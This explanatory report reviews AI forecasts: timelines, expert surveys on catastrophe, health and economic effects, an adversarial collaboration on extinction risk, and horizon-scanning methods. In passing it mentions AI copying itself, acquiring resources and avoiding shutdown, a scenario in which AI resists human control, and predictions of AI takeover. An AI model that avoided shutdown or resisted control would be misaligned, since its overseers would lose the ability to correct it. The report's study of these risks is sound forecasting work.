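After METR assessed Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

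This forecast also comes with a condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It relies heavily on METR's estimate, covering only one company, that progress had doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The authors published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

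Other people shortened their timelines after reading the same assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical. Those who changed their minds were largely reacting to one document, and often to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

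### Why the dates are decades apart

Some of the distance between 2027 and 2057 comes from the events that people are forecasting.

| Source of forecast | When made | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 50% by about 2057 | None, after conversion |
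| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | 2030 to 2035 | None stated |

Differing definitions can explain only part of the 30-year gap between the forecasts. An AI that does excellent AI research might still fail LEAP's test, which covers every non-physical occupation, so someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date and still put AGI in the 2030s or later. But the AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would soon learn to do the remaining work too. People who expect a long delay must think that automated researchers will arrive late, or that skill at AI research will not carry over quickly to law, management or teaching.

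The surveys are also six months apart. LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and might give earlier dates today. But their forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale rose only slightly during nine months of fast progress, so it would be surprising if they had all moved their dates to 2027.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work and move cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a laboratory could build a remarkable system in 2030 and most workplaces could still look much the same for years. They don't think a date for AGI is the right thing to forecast. Narayanan also co-wrote the LEAP paper.

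LEAP's forecasts of adoption only partly fit this picture. Murphy and colleagues estimate that generative AI assisted about 4% of US working hours in late 2024. The median forecast for 2030 is 18%, more than four times that share. Experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from less than 1%. Both increases would be fast for technologies that have to fit into existing businesses, but more than four-fifths of US working hours would still not involve generative AI.

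The argument for slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to consider patients, regulators and old computer systems, but an AI laboratory can give it to its own researchers the same day. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while most of the economy changes slowly, and for some years the AI Futures Project and *AI as Normal Technology* could both look right. They disagree about whether much more capable AI would later find ways around the obstacles to adoption or have to wait for people to remove them.

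## What harms and benefits do forecasters expect from AI?

The typical expert on the LEAP panel expects AI to cause at least one serious disaster by 2050, but also to make people healthier and richer. These experts think AI is unlikely to kill a large part of humanity, but they put that risk several times higher if AI advances quickly. The forecasts come from two surveys in mid-2026, one on harms (Wave 9) and one on benefits (Wave 10).

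### Accidents and attacks

In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these chances by each group's forecast for 2050 gives an overall chance of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters by 2035, and about 16% and 18% by 2031. These results are approximate because, as with the panel's AGI dates, they come from multiplying medians.

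The death threshold is far easier to reach than the financial one. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, or 0.5% of the $100 billion financial threshold. An airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system would count, but a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not.

Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure to cause the event, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected a transport accident or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. People may also disagree about whether AI caused an event, such as a missile strike planned partly with AI that kills 50 people.

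### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The institute also asked panelists about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress by 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives the experts' medians.

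| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is about twelve, but it depends on a forecast of 0.08%, and people find it hard to express such small probabilities. If the median expert had answered 0.2%, the ratio would have been five. The differences in percentage points are more informative. Experts associate rapid progress with less than one extra percentage point of risk by 2030 and with eight by 2100, so they place most of the danger well after 2030.

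The scenarios describe progress only up to 2030. AI could advance slowly until then and quickly afterwards, which may partly explain why the risk under slow progress rises to 1% by 2050.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to adopt protective rules.

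Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panelist, and the median among experts was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Dividing the 2% risk from AI under slow progress by 30% suggests a total risk of nearly 7%, so other causes would contribute about 5 percentage points in either scenario. Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate the causes this way, because they expect AI to play a part in almost any future catastrophe.

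Other experts have given much higher probabilities of "catastrophe", partly because they were judging smaller events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

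A loss of $100 billion would also count as a harm event in LEAP's survey, and LEAP's experts gave such an event about a 16% chance by 2031. The two groups' forecasts are therefore closer than they appear from the 21.5% and 1% figures. The MIT figures still look high, because if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The categories overlap, since a single cyberattack could fall under several of them, but they would have to overlap a great deal to bring that chance down to 16%.

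### Does rapid progress cause the extra risk?

The gap between 2% and 10% may not equal the risk that rapid AI progress would add, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from US politics. A bad economy may be more likely in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win.

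The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an arms race between states, and that a race raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40%. A race also makes developers careless, so the chance of catastrophe is 6% with a race and 1% without one, however fast AI advances. A forecaster reasoning correctly would give a 5% chance of catastrophe with rapid progress and 3% without it, even though speed itself has no effect. In this example, slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the chance of catastrophe.

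One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts with and without the race. In this example, the risk would be 6% at either speed with a race and 1% at either speed without one, so the apparent effect of speed would disappear. But each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of forecasts, and ten factors require 1,024. Alexander points out that this is far too many for people but feasible for AI forecasters. Nobody yet knows how good AI is at such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the result.

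LEAP's cybercrime forecasts are an example of the problem. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Nearly half of 2026 had already passed when the experts made these forecasts, and progress after 2026 cannot affect that year's losses. Faster progress in the remaining months might explain some of the $6 billion gap. The rest presumably comes from what each scenario implies about the present. Rapid progress through 2030 might imply, for example, that AI is already better at fraud than most people realise.

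The median expert forecasts for losses in 2031 are $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, or 52% more. Both look cautious, because reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025 and would reach about $84 billion in 2031 if they kept doubling every three years. However, experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion with rapid progress. Many panelists thought deepfakes and personalised messages would drive the increase.

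### Authoritarian rule and limits on AI releases

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian and the other eight as democracies. The median expert expects about the same number of authoritarian countries in the top ten in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of five or more. Panelists who gave higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

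It is hard to tell how much of that 25% is due to AI. Someone whose best guess is two authoritarian countries could still put the chance of four at 15% or 20%. To measure AI's effect, we would also need the probability of four under slow progress.

Governments may also restrict AI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

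On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order came close to qualifying, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released the models. Forecasters who expected an early restriction had pointed to Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. The June order was drastic, but it fits this last argument fairly well.

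### Health, wealth and happiness

In Wave 10, held from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI's benefits. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause many of these deaths. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty itself.

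The median expert expects US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a period as long as the one from 2023 to 2100. The rapid scenario implies a gain of 16 years, only about three more than in the earlier period. The slow scenario implies a gain of six years, about half the earlier gain.

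Experts expect rapid AI progress to raise economic growth more in rich countries than in poor ones. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades and would grow by 5% in 2050. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025 and would grow by about 6% in 2050. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that workers in poor countries could no longer use it to move into better jobs.

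The institute also asked how much US chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters predicted an average of about $450 in 2026 and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would want far more, which pulls the average up.

Forecasters expect hardly any change in happiness. People around the world rate their lives at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6 in every scenario. Panelists noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor Covid-19 had moved the average much. Some also expected the gains from AI to go to a few people, or feared that many would lose their sense of purpose. The ratings may not capture some real improvement, because people judge their lives against the best life they can imagine, and that may improve too.

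The benefits are large, but a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh them. The panel's estimate of catastrophe risk by 2050 is four percentage points higher if AI progress is rapid. An extra 4% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 32 million expected deaths, about as many as would be prevented by averting 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases for 28 years. This comparison leaves out every other benefit of AI and assumes that speed causes the whole gap between scenarios, so it cannot settle whether faster progress is better. But someone could accept all of the panel's forecasts and still want AI to slow down.

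### What economists expect

Economists expect AI to change the economy less than many AI researchers do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. The economists, on average, gave a 39% chance of slow AI progress by 2030, a 47% chance of moderate progress and a 14% chance of rapid progress.

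The table shows the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The third column gives their overall expectations, and the last gives their forecasts if progress is rapid by 2030.

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Unemployment rate | About 4% | 5% | 6% |
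| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The unemployment rate would rise only slightly under rapid AI progress because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of all adults with jobs is a clearer measure. It would be about 56% in 2050 after slow progress and 52% after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that the labour force would differ by about 10 million people between the two scenarios. They warn that AI may not explain all of these differences, because the scenarios would also differ in other ways.

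The forecasts also imply that most households would get only a small part of the gains. At the growth rates the economists expect under rapid progress, the US economy would more than double by 2050, while median household income would rise by 24%. Population growth would explain only some of that gap. The richest tenth would own a larger share of wealth than at any time since the late 1930s. Superforecasters were less worried about this concentration and expected the richest tenth to own about 75% of wealth whether or not progress is rapid.

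A growth rate of 3.5% seems low for the rapid scenario, in which by 2030 robots can help in any home or factory and AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, at no more than the cost of a person. By 2050 firms would have had twenty years to use this technology. Economists replied that electricity and personal computers also took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political unrest could hold growth back. The AI professionals expected 5.3%, close to the LEAP experts' figure for advanced economies. No group's forecast came near the 30% that some economists have discussed as a possible result of full automation. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

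The economists were also far from certain. Karger and colleagues combined every economist's range of possible outcomes under rapid AI progress, and the combined forecast gave roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050.

Economists disagreed mostly about how powerful AI would affect the economy, rather than about whether it would arrive. For GDP growth in 2030, economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the combined forecasts. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%.

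The last figure is tiny partly because economists expect the scenarios to have similar effects. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.4% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%, their overall forecasts still differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The scenarios were also broad, so two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had quite different AI systems in mind. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics.

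### Why forecasters disagree about extinction

Forecasters disagree much more about the worst outcomes. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters ended far apart on the likelihood of extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

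The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year. This is far worse than the loss of a tenth of humanity in LEAP's question.

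The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument may explain little of even that small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. It is also fairly normal for people in adversarial collaborations to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects, and about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

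### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them more. The concerned group would become somewhat less worried if several more years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

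Even so, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. That average can depend heavily on who is right about the next few years. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster thinks a positive finding is 80% likely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, or 25% overall. A sceptic thinks a positive finding is 10% likely and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and zero otherwise. Their gap of about 25 points would grow to 29 after a positive finding and shrink to 5 after a negative one. The concerned forecaster therefore expects a gap of about 24 points, and the sceptic expects about 7.

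The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the sceptics were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many ordinary capabilities. But each expected to learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds, perhaps because that would mean something surprising had happened.

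### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on questions about the long run. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy (average well-being below 4 out of 10) within the next thousand years.

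This agreement comes partly from the much longer period and partly from the wider range of bad outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues changed both at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. But timing clearly matters a great deal, since the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), asked whether that question covered a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well. He also thought the focus on extinction could be misleading, because he considered other extremely bad outcomes perhaps five times as likely.

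The two groups' dates rest on different starting points, neither of which is easy to test by 2030. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the record of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

The practical disagreement may be smaller than the gap between 0.12% and 20% suggests. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

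## How does horizon scanning work, and what do recent reports expect?

Horizon scanning is a search for what forecasting panels miss because their organisers didn't think to ask about it. *Models of Horizon Scanning*, from the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, includes "matters at the margins of current thinking" in that search.

Conservation scientists took up horizon scanning after biofuel policies caught them unprepared. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union soon adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which became clear only much later. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) suggests that they might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. Sutherland, an ecologist at Cambridge, ran the first global conservation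 scan in 2009 and has helped to run one every year since, on a yearly budget of about £9,000.

CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, calls this kind of search "exploratory" because the scanners don't know in advance what they will find. In "issue-centred" scanning, they start with an issue and look for further signs that it is emerging.

### The Delphi method

Most expert scans use some version of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, learn what the others think and why, and then answer again with that in mind. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group by reputation alone.

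Unlike many Delphi exercises, a newer version known as IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Participants discuss the issues openly but can go on disagreeing, and the organisers combine their private scores mathematically.

### One scan from start to finish

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used the IDEA version and documented every step.

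1. **Gathering.** A panel of six recruited 38 participants from six continents, about half of whom had taken part in an earlier scan. Each submitted two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact". The issues had to be specific, so a particular change in the rules for genetically modified organisms would qualify but "gain of function research" would not. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 issues remained.
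2. **Private scoring.** Participants gave each issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 for novelty, plausibility and impact combined. They also noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers kept the 41 issues with the highest average scores.
3. **Investigation.** At least two "cynics" researched each of the 41 issues, so that the person who had proposed it was not the only one who knew the subject well.
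4. **Discussion.** In October 2019, 25 of the participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken.
5. **Second scoring.** Participants scored each issue again, anonymously, after discussing it. The top 20 made the final list.

Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers standardised the scores before averaging them. They subtracted the participant's average from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation of that participant's scores. Suppose two people both give an issue 800. If the first has an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 50, her standardised score is 2. If the second has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, his is only 1.5, because a score of 800 is less unusual for him.

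The ranking changed a great deal between rounds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, were outside the top 20 at first. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion was effective. It may have been, but 13 of the original 38 participants missed the workshop, so part of the change could be due to who voted, and discussion can also make people's judgments worse.

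The organisers also secretly asked two participants to act as "devil's advocates" by proposing more speculative issues. Four of their issues reached the final list, whereas two ordinary participants would have supplied about one. This suggests that experts hold back their more speculative ideas unless someone asks for them.

Even so, the search for novelty had limited success. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, only slightly below the 71% for the short list of 41. But the participants were specialists, and an issue they knew could still be new to a government minister.

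A scan's results also depend heavily on who takes part. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle and colleagues, 2017), 27 participants from Britain and the United States cut 70 issues to 20. Only three years later, the 2020 list was substantially different. Research had moved on and the organisers had widened their definition of bioengineering, but half the participants were also new. Finding the right participants is a particular problem for technology scans. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have struggled to find people with a good grasp of a wide range of new technologies.

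### Scans, scenarios and forecasts

Experts use a scan to list developments that might matter, a scenario to describe how several developments could unfold together, and a forecast to estimate how likely a defined event is by a given date.

AI companions, chatbots used for friendship, therapy or romance, could appear in a horizon scan, a scenario or a forecast. Horizon scanners might list them as an emerging issue. In one scenario from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), many young people have come to depend on them by 2030, while populist parties campaign against AI. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that a quarter of British teenagers will use one every week by the end of 2030, and only this forecast could be scored for accuracy when the date arrives.

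The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first built its scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five major uncertainties about AI, such as how capable it would become and how widely people would use it, and described two extreme outcomes for each. This gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect of AI on jobs, and its text is entirely new.

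The experts chose the five scenarios for their variety, so although progress slows in two of them, that does not mean a slowdown has a 40% chance. GO-Science also assumes that the UK government does nothing new in response to AI. This lets officials test policies against each scenario, but the assumption will almost certainly prove false.

The two slow scenarios have the same score for AI capability, 1 out of 5, but different scores for security. In "Slow Burn", defences against misuse generally keep pace with attacks, and security scores 4. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, attackers gain the advantage, and security scores 2. Comparing the two shows that the harm depends largely on who has access to AI, which a forecast date for AGI would not show.

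### What the current reports expect

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* covers a much longer period and discusses technology mainly as it relates to defence. BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* summarises the latest annual conservation scan. The table also includes *Global Trends 2040*, from the US National Intelligence Council, as an older example.

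| Source | Published | Looks ahead to | Method | Main expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030, with notes on 2040 | Five scenarios from six uncertainties | AI becomes more capable and autonomous in every scenario; a few companies probably still dominate |
| Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 2030 | Four scenarios, expert interviews, extended trends | Anything from a plateau to AI that broadly surpasses people; robots mostly lag behind |
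| NATO Science and Technology Organization | April 2025 | 2045 | Six broad trends, rated for impact and timing | AI and quantum technology transform many industries; synthetic biology drives the next technological revolution |
| BES-Net | For 2026 | About ten years | Yearly expert scan, 15 issues | New AI tools, along with changes in food demand, oceans and forest finance, could affect conservation |
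| National Intelligence Council | March 2021 | 2040 | Scenarios and wide consultation | The pace and impact of technology probably increase |

GO-Science and the OECD's researchers agree that AI could surpass people at most mental work by 2030. GO-Science and NATO's analysts both expect rivalry between powerful states to drive technological progress. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* argues that NATO treats AI and quantum technology mainly as a contest between the United States and China, and so overlooks efforts such as India's $1.2 billion quantum programme.

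This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI reports share people and data. The OECD interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and one who worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped GO-Science with its scenarios. The OECD paper informed the 2026 edition of the safety report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The OECD and GO-Science scenarios both draw on METR's time horizons.

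The reports conflict most clearly on how little AI might improve. Hobbs and colleagues considered it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as in October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence. GO-Science, writing in June 2026, expected substantially better AI even in its slowest scenarios.

GO-Science has proved right, at least about mathematics and software. The OECD paper reports that AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of university-level mathematics, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts, so the OECD's scenario in which progress stalls was out of date within a year.

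Its faster scenarios may also come true early. Hobbs and colleagues expect that, if progress stays rapid, AI in 2030 will do many digital tasks that take a professional a month. Recent systems can finish some tasks that take about a working week, and that length would have to double about twice to reach a month. This would take about seven months at METR's latest rate or 14 at the old one, which would be between mid-2027 and early 2028. But the OECD's scenarios cover nine abilities, including creativity, social interaction and handling objects, and task length in software is weak evidence about most of them.

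### Why they give no probabilities

None of the five sources in the table gives a numerical probability for its main expectations about AI. Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign any because the future of AI was too uncertain, and GO-Science considered likelihoods outside the scope of its work. NATO's analysts express likelihood in words, calling it "highly likely", for example, that conflict in areas such as cyberspace will become more common over the next 20 years. They also asked respondents to rate each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10, but these ratings, like the World Economic Forum's severity score, do not measure probability.

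GO-Science rightly argues that calculating probabilities cannot remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, but officials still have to decide how much to spend on each possibility. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only in GO-Science's "Take-Off" scenario, in which AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and resists human control. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of such a future is above 2%. Anyone who decides on these grounds is judging, even if only implicitly, whether the probability is above that threshold.

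The text also implies some probabilities. GO-Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated until 2030, yet in the "Open Frontier" scenario many companies and countries compete in that market. GO-Science presumably considers that part of the scenario unlikely, and it would help readers to know how unlikely.

### What became of Global Trends

The US government no longer produces *Global Trends*, the series from which the World Economic Forum took the idea of structural forces. The series began in 1997 and appeared every four or five years, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column that criticizes its closure. Each edition looked 15 to 20 years ahead, and earlier editions raised the possibility of a global pandemic.

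In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and scrapped its draft of the 2025 edition. The closure was part of a reorganisation meant to cut her office's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave its reasons in its *Fact Sheet*, which said that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote political aims that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports ever had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials suspected that the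 real problem was the draft's discussion of climate change.

Outsiders have not seen the draft, so they cannot judge its quality. But conflict with a president's priorities is not an analytical fault, since long-range analysis is most useful when it identifies something the government has not planned for. The episode also shows that official foresight is vulnerable because the government that commissions it can stop it.

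### Do scans find things that matter?

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland et al., 2019) examines what happened to each of the 15 topics from the first global conservation scan.

| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five big successes include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data. The scan seems to have been early. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics. Kemp and colleagues estimate that the conservation scans picked up microplastics and synthetic meat about six years before they caught the public's attention.

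The success rate is 33% if only the five widespread topics count as successes and 73% if the moderate ones do too. In their article for a general audience, Sutherland and Ockendon say that "almost all" of the topics have grown in importance, which is generous for 11 out of 15. The organisers were also reviewing their own work.

The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison. Many subjects attract more research papers and news stories over a decade, and nobody knows how many of 15 topics would have done as well if one well-read ecologist had chosen them, or if they had been picked at random from the scientific journals of 2009.

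Timing is even harder to predict. In their 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues expected adaptable vaccine platforms and similar technologies for fighting pandemics to matter most more than ten years later. By May 2020, many candidate Covid-19 vaccines used such platforms. Wintle and colleagues had chosen the right subject, but a government that relied on their timetable would have thought it could wait.

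### Why misses are hard to count

Counting the misses of a 15-topic scan is harder than counting its hits, because a reviewer needs a second list of everything that was obscure at the time of the scan and later became important. Someone would have to compile that list independently of the original scan and define "obscure" and "important". No such list exists for conservation. People usually notice a miss only after the damage is plain, as they did with biofuels.

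Horizon scanning has come closer to a proper test in health services, because new drugs and devices are easier to count. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated a British early-warning service as if it were a medical test, comparing its predictions about which technologies would have a large impact with expert opinion three to five years later. The following counts are a reconstruction that fits the paper's published percentages.

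| | Had a large impact | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service predicted a large impact | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Service did not | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

The service caught 5 of the 7 technologies that had a large impact (71%), but only 5 of its 36 warnings were right (14%). That is still more than twice the rate expected from choosing at random, about 6%. When the service expected no large impact, it was right 98% of the time, only slightly better than the 94% it would have scored by predicting no large impact for every technology.

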